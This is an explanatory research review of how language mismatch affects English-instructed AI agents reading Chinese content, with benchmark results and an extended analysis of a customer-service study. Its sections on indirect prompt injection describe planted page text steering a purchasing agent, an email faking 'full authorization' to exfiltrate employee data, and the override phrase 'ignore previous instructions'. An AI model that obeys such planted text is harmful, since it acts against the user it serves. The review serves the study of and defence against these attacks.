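# Can Chinese-language content mislead AI agents instructed in English? Evidence on language mismatch in tool-using agents

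## How an agent comes to read one language while working in another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a search engine or a database. The user gives instructions in one language (the task language), but the agent may read pages, documents, tool descriptions and tool results in another (the content language). A language mismatch occurs when the two differ. This is common in trade and research, where an English speaker often needs something that exists only on a Chinese website.

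When an agent instructed in English reads Chinese content, the practical question is whether it does its job worse than it would with the same content in English. The security question is whether someone who controls the Chinese content can make the agent believe falsehoods or act against its user, or whether the change of language makes such an attack harder.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent, in English, to find a supplier for 2,000 food-grade steel water bottles at under three dollars each and to request a quote. The agent searches the web and opens a Ningbo factory's product page, which is entirely in Chinese.

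### What goes into the model

The model requests the page, and a program outside the model fetches it, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool name and parameter values, here perhaps a fetching tool and the page's address. The program then sends the model the whole conversation again: the manager's message, the model's request, and the text of the page. For tools that the developer's program runs, the page text arrives inside a user message, the same type of message that carries the manager's words, but is labeled as a tool result. The model reads all this and either makes another call or gives its final answer.

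After a few rounds, the English instruction and the Chinese sales copy are in one long input. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) write that the system turns sources with different levels of trust into a single sequence of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and the same layers of the network handle all of them. No part of the architecture separates instructions from data.

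Older software has such a separation. A database can accept a customer's name as a parameter and never run it as a command, whatever the customer types. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can still wrap fetched text in markers or add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

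Companies also train their models to respect the difference. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to treat instructions inside tool results and documents as information, not as commands it must heed. Because the model learns this norm, it can follow it on most inputs and still fail on some. The Chinese text has no special status in any of this, so if the change of language helps a model keep the factory's words apart from the manager's, that help has to come from training.

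### Four ways to get the supplier wrong

Suppose the agent comes back with a bad recommendation. At least four quite different things could have happened.

The agent may have misread the page, even though the page is accurate and every tool worked. The factory lists its minimum order as 1万件. The character 万 means ten thousand, so the factory accepts no order below 10,000 bottles, and the manager wants 2,000. An agent that reads the figure as 1,000 will recommend a supplier that is bound to turn the order down.

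An agent can also read the page correctly and then send a tool a value in the wrong language. Suppose it looks up the factory in the manager's supplier database, which stores city names in English. It copies 宁波 from the page into the city field, but the database only has "Ningbo", so the search returns nothing. The agent then reports that the company has never dealt with this factory, which may be false. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call this error argument language mismatch, meaning that the model picks the right tool and parameter names but enters the value in the wrong language. In their example, a user orders food in Spanish and the model fills in the order in English. Their rule is that values from the user stay in the user's language unless the tool requires another. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes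 the reverse error, in which the model copies a user's non-English words into a tool that expects English.

Both of those accounts start from the user's wording, whereas 宁波 comes from the page. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, uses a definition that covers both cases. It includes any localised value that a model passes where the tool expects a fixed key, as well as cases where a model reasoning in another language mishandles an English tool result.

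A third possibility is that the agent believes a false claim. The page says the bottles have passed a food-contact test when they have not. The agent translates the sentence correctly but misjudges the source and reports the claim to the manager as fact. An English page could make the same false claim, so the language matters only if the agent trusts or checks Chinese sources differently from English ones.

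Finally, the agent may obey a planted instruction, which is text that a third party puts into content to make an agent act on it. Suppose the factory has added a line in pale grey type near the bottom of its page, telling AI purchasing assistants to stop comparing suppliers and place the order there. If the agent does so, the factory has carried out an indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never had access to the agent and only wrote something it would later read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which hidden text in an apartment listing gets an agent to pick that listing regardless of what the user wanted.

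Some web pages already contain instructions planted for AI models to follow. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two search engines for internet-connected servers, which confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on some 11,700 pages. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The published search phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", are in English, so the search probably missed instructions written only in Chinese.

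Gupta and Tembey stress that the presence of a planted instruction does not mean the agent obeyed it. An agent that quotes the grey line to the manager as suspicious has encountered an attack but has not fallen for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still spoil a task when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance through the values that end up in a tool call. A false bank account number on the Ningbo page would spoil the task this way.

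The hardest distinction to draw is between believing a text and obeying it. Suppose the grey text contains no order and reads only, "The buyer has already approved this factory." An agent that accepts this claim will probably stop comparing suppliers, which is what the factory wanted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that real attacks increasingly take this form. It reproduces an English email claiming that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to look up employee profiles and submit the data to an outside system. In testing against ChatGPT, with an English request, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI argues that catching such a message with a filter that screens incoming text becomes as hard as catching a lie.

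An experimenter can still distinguish the four failures in most cases, though not from a score that records only whether the task failed. Giving the agent a good English translation of the page should prevent misreading but leave the false certificate as persuasive as before. A value in the wrong language shows up in the log of tool calls. To test for obedience, the experimenter runs the agent on the same page with and without the grey line and compares what it does.

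### What a language barrier might be

People who suggest that Chinese acts as a barrier to English-prompted agents could have any of three claims in mind.

One view is that instructions in Chinese, such as the factory's grey line, don't influence an agent whose user writes in English. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction) wouldn't explain why the line failed, because a model that didn't understand it looks just as safe as one that understood it and declined. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found this ambiguity in a related setting, in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. Their users made harmful requests in English, and the agent fetched a page translated into Chinese and had to answer in Chinese. An automated audit of the harmless answers from four small open models classed only 50.5%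 as genuine refusals. Another 28.4% were unusable as answers, and 8.4% declined because of the language. For four commercial models, the share of genuine refusals was 76.6%. The harm in that study came from the user rather than from planted text, but in both settings any safety that depends on poor Chinese will disappear as models improve.

Another claim is that publishing in Chinese keeps English-prompted agents from using a site. Some site owners evidently do want to keep agents off, since Khodayari and colleagues found around 4,000 planted instructions meant to protect a site's data. Whether Chinese alone would keep agents off depends on their ordinary competence, which can be measured by how often an English-prompted agent completes its task on Chinese pages.

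These two claims are in tension because the better an agent reads the product page, the better it can read the grey line. An agent that makes full use of Chinese sites therefore loses any protection that came from not understanding them, and would need some other reason to resist the line.

The last claim is that an operator can keep attacks out by discarding everything in Chinese before it reaches the model. Such a filter would remove the grey line, but it would also remove content from the factory and every other supplier that publishes only in Chinese, and it would not stop an attacker who writes in English. David C warns against a similar habit, blocking known bad phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

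A security barrier must stop an attack reliably, not just usually, even when the attacker knows about it and adapts. Switching languages takes an attacker very little effort, so if planted text works better in English than in Chinese, the factory can write its grey line in English.

### Separating mismatch from plain difficulty

If English-prompted agents fail more often on Chinese pages, the cause could be the language mismatch, or Chinese pages could be harder for the model whatever language the user writes in. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to vary the language of both the prompt and the page.

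Let S(t,c) be the success rate, in per cent, when the task is in language t and the content is in language c, where each is either English (E) or Chinese (Z). This gives four conditions. The numbers below are invented.

| | English content | Chinese content |
|---|---|---|
| English task | S(E,E) = 70 | S(E,Z) = 64 |
| Chinese task | S(Z,E) = 62 | S(Z,Z) = 60 |

The cost of Chinese content to an English task is S(E,E) − S(E,Z), or 6 points. This is what the office manager cares about. But a Chinese-speaking manager with the same errand also loses something when the content is Chinese: S(Z,E) − S(Z,Z), or 2 points. Averaged over the two managers, Chinese content costs 4 points. The English-speaking manager loses 2 points more than that average, and those 2 points are the mismatch effect proper:

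½ [S(E,E) + S(Z,Z) − S(E,Z) − S(Z,E)] = ½ (70 + 60 − 64 − 62) = 2

So of the 6 points lost, 4 are due to the Chinese content itself and 2 to the mismatch. Those 2 points are also the difference between the average score when the languages match (65) and when they differ (63). For the Chinese-speaking manager, Chinese content lowers the score by 4 points but adds back 2 because it matches the language of the task, leaving a net loss of 2. The mismatch effect can also be zero or negative, and a negative value would mean that agents did better when the languages differed.

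Small effects like this are hard to measure. With 500 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the mismatch effect in this example would be about 2.1 points, as large as the effect itself. Reducing the standard error to one point would take roughly 2,300 runs per condition, though using the same tasks in all four conditions usually lowers the number needed.

Many benchmarks measure only some of the table's cells. A test that translates everything compares S(E,E) with S(Z,Z), and in the example it would report a drop of 10 points without testing English instructions on Chinese content. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translates the instructions into eleven languages, including Chinese, and deliberately leaves the agent's surroundings mainly in English. It therefore compares S(E,E) with S(Z,E), the reverse of the manager's situation.

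*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) sets the languages of the instruction, the content and the response independently. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) separately switches the user's language and the language of the agent's documents in simulated customer service. The label "content language" can be too coarse, since in *SEATauBench* (2026) the tool descriptions within a single run are in up to five languages. The language of the answer can also matter. Nawal and colleagues held an English request and a translated page fixed, and found harmful answers 12.3 points more common in four commercial models when they required the answer in the page's language (Chinese or Hindi) instead of English.

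For attacks, the language of the planted instruction is a third factor. A(t,c,p) is the attack success rate, with p the language of the planted text, so there are now eight conditions, and a higher rate is worse. The Ningbo factory can write its grey line in Chinese, which blends into the page, or in English, which matches the manager's request. English text aimed at agents has turned up on Chinese services in two incidents. Comparing A(E,Z,Z) with A(E,Z,E) shows which version works better on the English-speaking manager's agent. If the English version does, that might be because it matches the task or because models follow English commands more readily. Testing the same page and English line under a Chinese task, A(Z,Z,E), helps to decide, because the line no longer matches the task. An experimenter who translates the page and the planted line together gets only A(E,E,E) and A(E,Z,Z), and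 any difference between them could come from either translation.

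## A customer-service test that switches the user's language and the agent's documents separately

Junjie Chen's October 2026 study nearly fills all four cells of the table in the previous section. Chen mainly wanted to check the software that grades agents, and treated language as one setting that might affect the grades. The experiments use *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests for an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent never sees.

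### How a run works

A shop customer might want to exchange one item in an order and get a refund for another. The agent has a written policy on what it may do. It looks up the order and changes it through tools, because it has no direct access to the shop's database. When the conversation ends, the benchmark computes a reward r that is either 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. The database check works the same way in any language, but the r_output check searches the agent's messages for fixed strings, so their language can affect the result.

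Chen varied the language in which the simulated customer writes, English or Chinese, and the language of three documents that the agent reads: the policy, the tool descriptions, and the error messages from failed tool calls. The customer's language corresponds to the task language, and the documents' language stands in for the content language.

The database stayed in English throughout, including names, addresses and product identifiers, because Chen regarded it as data and not as part of the prompt. An agent with "Chinese" documents therefore still looked up English records. Chen also kept the English form of any value that a tool accepts in only one spelling, so that no tool call would fail the way the search for 宁波 did. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, shows one such failure, in which the model GLM-5.2 went wrong because the conversation and the values accepted by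 the tools were in different languages. Chen's design rules out that error, so the results don't show how common it is.

The main experiment used English documents and 30 of the shop tasks. Four agents each attempted every task with customers writing in each language. Six models played the customer, and Chen ran each combination three times, for a total of 4,320 runs.

### The grader that passed failed runs

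Most of those runs first received the wrong grade, or the right one by luck. τ-bench's grading function works out what the database should look like by resetting it and carrying out the correct actions itself. Chen discovered that the function never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in normal use, because the function takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset, and the benchmark's own program uses that result and doesn't grade again. Chen's program graded each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the correct solution, so the agent passed. Even an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

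Chen could not repeat the experiment exactly because the company serving the models offers neither fixed versions nor reproducible outputs. Chen instead replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, and all 33,402 tool outputs matched the recorded ones character for character. The replay also reproduced the grades of 137 runs that had hit the step limit and so never reached the faulty code. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 of the 4,320 runs changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way.

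| Agent | Success as first graded | Success after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The agents' scores fell by different amounts, which distorted comparisons between them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9 points more than Qwen3.7-Plus and dropped from first place to third. Uneven losses could distort comparisons between languages in the same way.

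The fault could hide a real language effect. If an agent completes 70% of tasks for customers who write in English and 60% for those who write in Chinese, a grader that passes almost every run that ends normally will report roughly 97% for both.

The fault could also create a false difference between languages. Suppose the agent's actual success rate is 65% in each language, but 2% of the English runs and 8% of the Chinese runs hit the step limit. The fault doesn't affect those runs, so they correctly fail, but the grader passes all the others. The reported scores would then differ by six points, with 98% in English and 92% in Chinese.

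The search for fixed strings could mislead in a similar way. By Chen's totals, 121 of the 247 runs that failed under the faulty grading had passed the database check and failed only on the strings. After rescoring, 54 of 1,491 failures were of this kind. The faulty score therefore depended far more than the corrected one on the wording of replies, the part of the grade most sensitive to language.

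### What the customer's language changed

After rescoring, Chen found no detectable difference in overall success between English-writing and Chinese-writing customers. However, one agent, Qwen3.8-Flash, broke down mid-conversation at different rates for the two groups. Chen calls this a collapse and defines it as at least five replies in a row with no tool call and at most two tokens each, which is roughly a word or nothing at all.

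To check this mechanical rule, Chen had a model from another family judge all 106 collapsed runs and 106 others, without telling it what the study was testing. Its judgments matched the rule's in 98.1% of the 210 cases where it gave a usable verdict, at about the same rate in both languages.

With English documents, Qwen3.8-Flash collapsed in 6.5% of 540 runs when the customer wrote in English and in 13.1% of 540 runs when the customer wrote in Chinese. These are all 106 collapses, so the other three agents never collapsed in the main experiment. Chen puts the language effect on this agent at a factor of two to ten, but it is a factor of two when pooled over the six models playing the customer.

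These collapses are compatible with the flat success rate. Qwen3.8-Flash accounts for a quarter of the runs, so even if every extra collapse had turned a success into a failure, overall success would have fallen by only 1.7 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 30 tasks.

The airline tasks count against the idea that the agent struggled in the shop because Chinese-writing customers were paired with English documents, the reverse of the office manager's mismatch. Chen ran Qwen3.8-Flash on all 50 airline tasks, 1,200 runs in total, and the effect reversed. The agent collapsed in 9.7% of runs with English-writing customers and 4.3% with Chinese-writing ones. The language effects in the shop and the airline differ by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 16.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Airline success was 2 points lower with Chinese-writing customers, but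 the interval runs from 7 points lower to 3 points higher.

Chen had decided in advance how to interpret such a reversal, and so withdrew any general claim that an agent is more or less reliable when the customer writes in Chinese. The shop and airline tests differed in tasks, tools and difficulty, so it is unclear which of these reversed the effect. Translation may also have contributed. A model translated the airline scripts into Chinese. Chen used a program to check that numbers, dates and identifiers were preserved, then read the text once, but no second translator checked the meaning.

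The simulated customer may also explain itself less clearly or give up sooner in Chinese, which would make the task harder however well the agent handles the language. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Chen uses the same customer model in both languages, which removes that variation but doesn't show whether the model plays the customer equally well in each.

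### Translating one document at a time

Chen also tested which of the agent's documents mattered. Qwen3.8-Flash repeated the shop tasks with one document in Chinese and the other two in English, for 3,240 new runs. Half the customers wrote in English and half in Chinese. The table combines both groups and also includes earlier runs with all three documents in English or all three in Chinese. Each row covers 1,080 runs.

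| Documents in Chinese | Collapse rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | – |
| Error messages only | 4.5% | −5.3 |
| Policy only | 2.6% | −7.2 |
| Tool descriptions only | 0.6% | −9.2 |
| All three | 1.8% | −8.1 |

Collapses were less frequent with every translation. The success rate also rose by about 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 52.5%, when only the policy or only the error messages were in Chinese. The intervals around both gains are wide, and the lower end of the policy interval is only 0.8 points.

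The evidence that translating each of the three documents helped is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. Translating the tool descriptions alone did better than translating everything, but by only 1.1 points. Chen calculates that this design had a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, compared with 85% for a difference of 4 points. Chen also notes that translating everything had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects. That sum is almost 22 points, more than any translation could have achieved, because the agent collapsed in fewer than 10% of runs to begin with.

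The error messages mattered least, although Chen had predicted they would matter most because the breakdowns seemed to start when a tool reported that it couldn't find the customer. The benefit of Chinese documents therefore remains unexplained.

Length was one possible cause, since the Chinese policy has only 36% as many characters as the English one and the Chinese tool descriptions have 66%. But when Chen padded the Chinese documents until the whole prompt was as long as the English version, the collapse rate changed by less than half a point. Overall length is therefore an unlikely cause, although Chen didn't pad the documents one at a time.

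Timing is harder to rule out, because the single-document runs took place at least a day after the English ones and the provider could have changed the model in between. However, the runs with all three documents in Chinese also came from an earlier period, and they show much the same fall. Chinese instructions may also simply suit a model built by a Chinese company. All four agents use such models, so Chen's data can't be used to test this. Chen had planned to add an agent from another vendor to the airline experiment but dropped it after it didn't collapse in any of 120 pilot runs.

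### The English-writing customer with Chinese documents

The office manager's situation corresponds to an English-writing customer served by an agent whose three documents are all in Chinese. Chen ran this condition 540 times. The ablation results pool these runs with those for Chinese-writing customers, so they give only an upper limit on the condition's collapse rate. With all documents in Chinese, there were 19 collapses in 1,080 runs. Even if all 19 happened with English-writing customers, the rate for those customers would be 3.5%.

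| Collapse rate, shop tasks | English documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| English-writing customer | 6.5% | between 0 and 3.5% |
| Chinese-writing customer | 13.1% | between 0 and 3.5% |

When customers write in English, Chinese documents reduce collapses by at least 3 points. This is surprising if you expected Chinese text to disrupt an agent working in English.

The mismatch effect, the gap in collapse rates between matched and mismatched cells, can only be given as a range because the split of the 19 collapses between the right-hand cells is unknown. If all 19 belong to the English-writing customers, the agent collapsed in 3.2% of matched runs and 8.3% of mismatched ones. If all 19 belong to the Chinese-writing customers, the figures are 5.0% and 6.6%. The mismatch is therefore associated with an increase in collapses of between 1.6 and 5.1 percentage points.

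That range is weak evidence of a mismatch effect. It comes almost entirely from Chinese-writing customers with English documents, the reverse of the manager's case. It could also arise because collapses are so rare with Chinese documents that the customer's language can barely change their number. If Chinese-writing customers caused twice as many collapses with either set of documents, the formula would still give a mismatch effect of about 2.7 points. The difference that produces the result also reverses in the airline tasks, which Chen ran only with English documents.

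Even a range like this can't be calculated for success rates, because the published figures for the Chinese documents combine the two groups of customers. Chen has released the record of every run, so anyone could calculate the missing rates.

These documents also differ from a Ningbo factory's product page. The policy and the tool descriptions come from the company that operates the agent, and the agent is supposed to follow them. They aren't meant to sell anything or deceive anyone. Of the three, only the error messages reach the agent as tool results, the way a web page does, and they are short fixed strings. An agent could handle all three well and still misread 1万件 on a real website.

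### Chinese tool descriptions in a related benchmark

*SEATauBench*, which adapts a successor of τ-bench, includes another version of the manager's direction. In one setting, the conversation, policy and database are in English and only the tool descriptions are in Chinese. The agent Kimi-K2.5 completed 70.0% of the airline tasks in that setting, against 70.7% with everything in English, and 95.3% of the telecom support tasks, against 99.7%. On the shop tasks it did better with Chinese descriptions, 67.3% against 56.1%, but it also did better there with descriptions in each of the four other languages tested, so the English run probably went unusually badly.

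The two agents tested with foreign-language tool descriptions averaged 55% success over all five languages, about 3 points below their 58% average in English. The benchmark's headline figures show a larger drop, from 62% to 55%, because the 62% also includes a third agent. *J-tau* tests the reverse, a Japanese conversation with English tools, and also finds no substantial loss for capable models.

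Scores drop much more when *SEATauBench* puts everything into Chinese, including the database. Qwen3-235B then completes 26.6% of the shop tasks, compared with 57.9% in English. Chen found that Chinese documents helped a different Qwen model with shop tasks, but left the database unchanged. *SEATauBench* used a model to translate the database, and a later check found that 615 of the 2,978 order items in the Chinese version had a different product name from the one in the shop's catalogue. The published scores predate the corrections, so an agent asked to exchange one of those items may have failed because it couldn't match the order to the catalogue, rather than because its Chinese was poor.

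## Web tasks and tool calls across languages

Chen's agents worked with three short documents and a handful of tools. The office manager's agent would have to navigate an entire foreign website, and published scores on such tasks can be very low. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a real browser. It completed none of its tasks on a German site or an Italian site, and 2.9% on a Japanese one. On two English-language health sites, those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, it completed 8.2% and 6.0%.

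### Foreign websites

Huang and colleagues generated their tasks automatically. A program followed a site's links to map its pages, picked two related pages, and had a model write a question that needed both. One task was to find the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair customers rate higher. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

It's unclear whether these tests involved a language mismatch, because Huang and colleagues don't state the language of the questions. Their question-writing template is in English but doesn't specify a language for the questions. A model following it might write English questions about a German site, which would create a mismatch, or it might write German ones. The list of sites includes two Chinese health sites, but there is no Chinese score.

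Even if the questions were all in English, the comparison would be weak because each language has its own website. Success varied widely even among the English sites, with agents doing much worse on the sportswear shop Under Armour than on the music database MusicBrainz. The German site may simply be hard to navigate. A site that publishes the same pages in two languages would be a better test.

The scores are also so low that a few tasks could change the comparison. Huang and colleagues give no task counts for it, but 2.9% would match one success in 35 tasks, and 6.0% would match three in 50. An agent with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 35 tasks about 11% of the time. The 8.2% for the CDC site is also puzzling, because the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper as the success rate on tasks that combine the CDC site with the medical site WebMD. A second agent, AgentOccam, also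 did worse on the foreign sites, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both agents used the same sites.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *X-WebAgentBench*, avoided the problem of different sites by translating a single one, the simulated English online shop WebShop. They translated both the customers' requests and the product pages into 14 languages, including Chinese, so the task and content languages always match. GPT-4o scored 41.65 out of 100 in Chinese, compared with an average of 37.11 over the 14 languages. The scores include partial credit for purchases that meet some of the customer's requirements, so they aren't the share of tasks completed. The other four models also scored higher in Chinese than their own averages.

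Wang and colleagues report that agents do over 20% worse in other languages than in English. But their English scores come from earlier work on the original shop, which offers more products than their version. They also translated the requests with Google Translate and the product pages with GPT-4, because each had done better at that job in a pilot. The two systems can translate the same color or material differently, so an agent could miss the right product because of the translation. Human reviewers checked the final 200 requests per language and the matching products, which should have removed the worst mismatches.

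In this shop, translating the Chinese site into English mostly made results worse. GPT-4o's Chinese score fell to 34.80 when Google Translate translated everything into English, and to 20.98 when GPT-4o did the translation itself. Of the five models, only Llama3-8B, the weakest in Chinese, scored higher with Google Translate.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents a tool for translating pages into English, but no agent used it in any of the 14 languages. They attribute this to overconfidence. However, the customer was writing in the same language as the page, so the agent had little reason to translate, and GPT-4o's scores in Chinese suggest that it was right not to. An agent with an English-speaking user might behave differently.

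### Chinese and English instructions for the same office work

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the user's language. Its agents operate a virtual Windows computer and do office work that usually involves several programs, such as moving figures from a spreadsheet into an email. Gemini-3-flash, working from screenshots, completed 17.13% of tasks with Chinese instructions and 20.00% with English ones. It passed 43.59% of the intermediate checks in Chinese and 46.77% in English.

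The evidence for what Li and colleagues call a persistent gap is thin. The benchmark has 181 tasks, so the difference is about five completed tasks, and the standard error of that difference would be around 4 points if the runs were independent. The Chinese and English runs also don't seem to have used the same tasks. At one difficulty level, the Chinese score of 15.00% is 12 out of 80 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives the English score of 15.87%, which matches 10 out of 63. If the English run left out some tasks, those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

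It is also unclear which instructions matched the content. The Windows interface was essentially in one language, and Li and colleagues mention that the model had trouble opening Chinese files, so at least some of the content was Chinese. The English instructions may have been the mismatched ones, in which case the agent did slightly better with mismatched instructions.

### The right value in the wrong language

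Navigation failures are hard to trace to language, but a single tool call is much easier to check. Suppose a Chinese-speaking user asks for the weather in New York over the next seven days. The model interprets the request correctly, picks the right tool, `get_weather`, and sets the number of days to 7. For the location, it copies 纽约, the Chinese name for New York, from the user's message. The call fails because the weather program accepts only English place names.

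Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, named this error "parameter value language mismatch". They used GPT-5 to translate requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard English test of tool use, into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language that is scarce in training data. Speakers of each language checked the translations. The tool names, the tool descriptions and the values that the test accepts stayed in English. Each test is one request and the model's response, without a conversation or any web pages.

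Luo and colleagues presented the study in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Their paper shows the results mostly in charts, but *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* gives the numbers for five models and credits them to that study. Two researchers worked on both papers, and the second reports the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the results.

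| Error rate by language of the request | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

These rates include errors of every kind, but two results suggest that copied words are the main cause of the rise in Chinese. One is that all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which would be very odd if the problem were comprehension. Luo and colleagues found that models readily copy Chinese words into a tool call but seldom copy Igbo ones. A larger share of the errors in Igbo came from misunderstanding the request.

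Luo and colleagues also tested requests written in Chinese except for the values the tool needed, which stayed in English. The user in the example would write "New York" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. This removed most of the mismatches. Some models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-70B, made fewer errors than with full translation, and in some cases no more than with the English original.

Part of the increase comes from strict scoring, which counts a value as correct only if it exactly matches the expected text. Luo and colleagues give the example of "queen-size bed", which has no close equivalent in many languages, so they accepted translations that mean "a large bed". A model that reasonably translates this back into English as "large bed" fails the test. Paraphrasing the English requests without translating them also raised the error rate substantially. A real shop's search tool might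 well accept "large bed", but a database that stores cities under fixed names would still reject 纽约.

Luo and colleagues tried three simple remedies: telling the model to pass all values in English, translating the whole request into English first, and translating the values after the model had produced them. All three reduced the mismatches in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought errors down to the English level. Models did not consistently follow the instruction to use English values. Translating the request first generally worked better than translating the values afterwards, because the request provided context for the translation, but it sometimes changed wording that the tool required.

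All of this assumes that the tool requires English input. The same tool call could pass under Chauhan and colleagues' rule, which favors the user's language. The model needs information about which language each field requires, and English field names can be a poor guide.

### Dates, decimals and other local conventions

An agent can write a value in the right language but still follow the wrong local convention. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,600 office tasks for eight settings: American and British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Each task's instructions and files are in the same language. In one French task, the agent calculates a mileage payment and emails the amount to the treasurer. The correct answer is 42,56 euros, with a decimal comma, and an agent that writes 42.56 fails.

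Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed runs and sorted them by type of error. Wrong local conventions accounted for 6.8% of the failures in English settings, 21.4% in the other settings and 26.9% in Chinese. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents make the mistake unless one also knows how often they fail.

GPT-5, for instance, failed about 43% of the English tasks and 61% of the Chinese ones. If the shares above held for GPT-5, wrong conventions would have caused about 3% of its English runs and 16% of its Chinese runs to fail. That would explain most of the 18-point gap and would fit Ranaldi and colleagues' view that this error is the main reason for lower scores outside English. But the shares combine failures from all the models tested, so this is only a rough estimate.

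The Chinese figure is also based on few runs. The overall share was 15.2%, which implies that about 170 of the 400 failures were in English and 230 were in the other six settings. If those 230 were spread evenly, fewer than 40 were in Chinese. The published examples of the error, such as an American date order in an Italian document, are European. Chinese uses a decimal point as English does, so the Chinese errors presumably involve something other than decimal marks, perhaps dates.

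Ranaldi and colleagues wrote separate tasks for each setting instead of translating them, and they warn against attributing the differences to language alone. The results also depend on the model. Qwen-3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly lower than GPT-5 in English but higher in Chinese, at 43.5% to GPT-5's 38.8%.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*WORLDBENCH* tests two generations of OpenAI models on the same tasks. GPT-4o scored 44.7% in American English and 28.7% in Chinese, while GPT-5 scored 57.4% and 38.8%. GPT-5 did much better in both languages, but its gap was slightly larger, at 18.6 points compared with 16.0. The relative gap narrowed slightly, as GPT-4o's Chinese score was 64% of its English score and GPT-5's was 68%.

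*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested later models as agents using simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Both the user's instructions and the contents of the apps were translated into ten languages. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
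|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Scores fell most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, partly because agents calling tools overlooked the different forms a name can take. Allowing three attempts also makes Claude Opus 4.7's gap between English and other languages look smaller. The gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when the model had to succeed all three times. It could often still solve the task in other languages, but less reliably.

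Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's extra failures to the model, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the automatic grader. Five people reviewed a sample and agreed with the labels in 91% of cases. By that breakdown, the model itself accounts for roughly 8 points of the 14-point gap on a single attempt.

The gap nearly closed on tasks where the agent has to adjust to changes while it works. Claude Opus 4.7 lost only 2.6 points outside English on these tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.3. Making a model larger doesn't seem to close the gap everywhere. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the model with the lowest average score and 12.7 for the largest model, which had the highest. Again, the relative gap was slightly smaller for the stronger model, which scored about 60% as high in other languages as in English, compared with about 55% for the weaker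 one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in the table.

### An English-speaking user on a Chinese site

Most of these tests either translate everything or pair a foreign-language user with English tools, so their error rates don't necessarily apply to the office manager.

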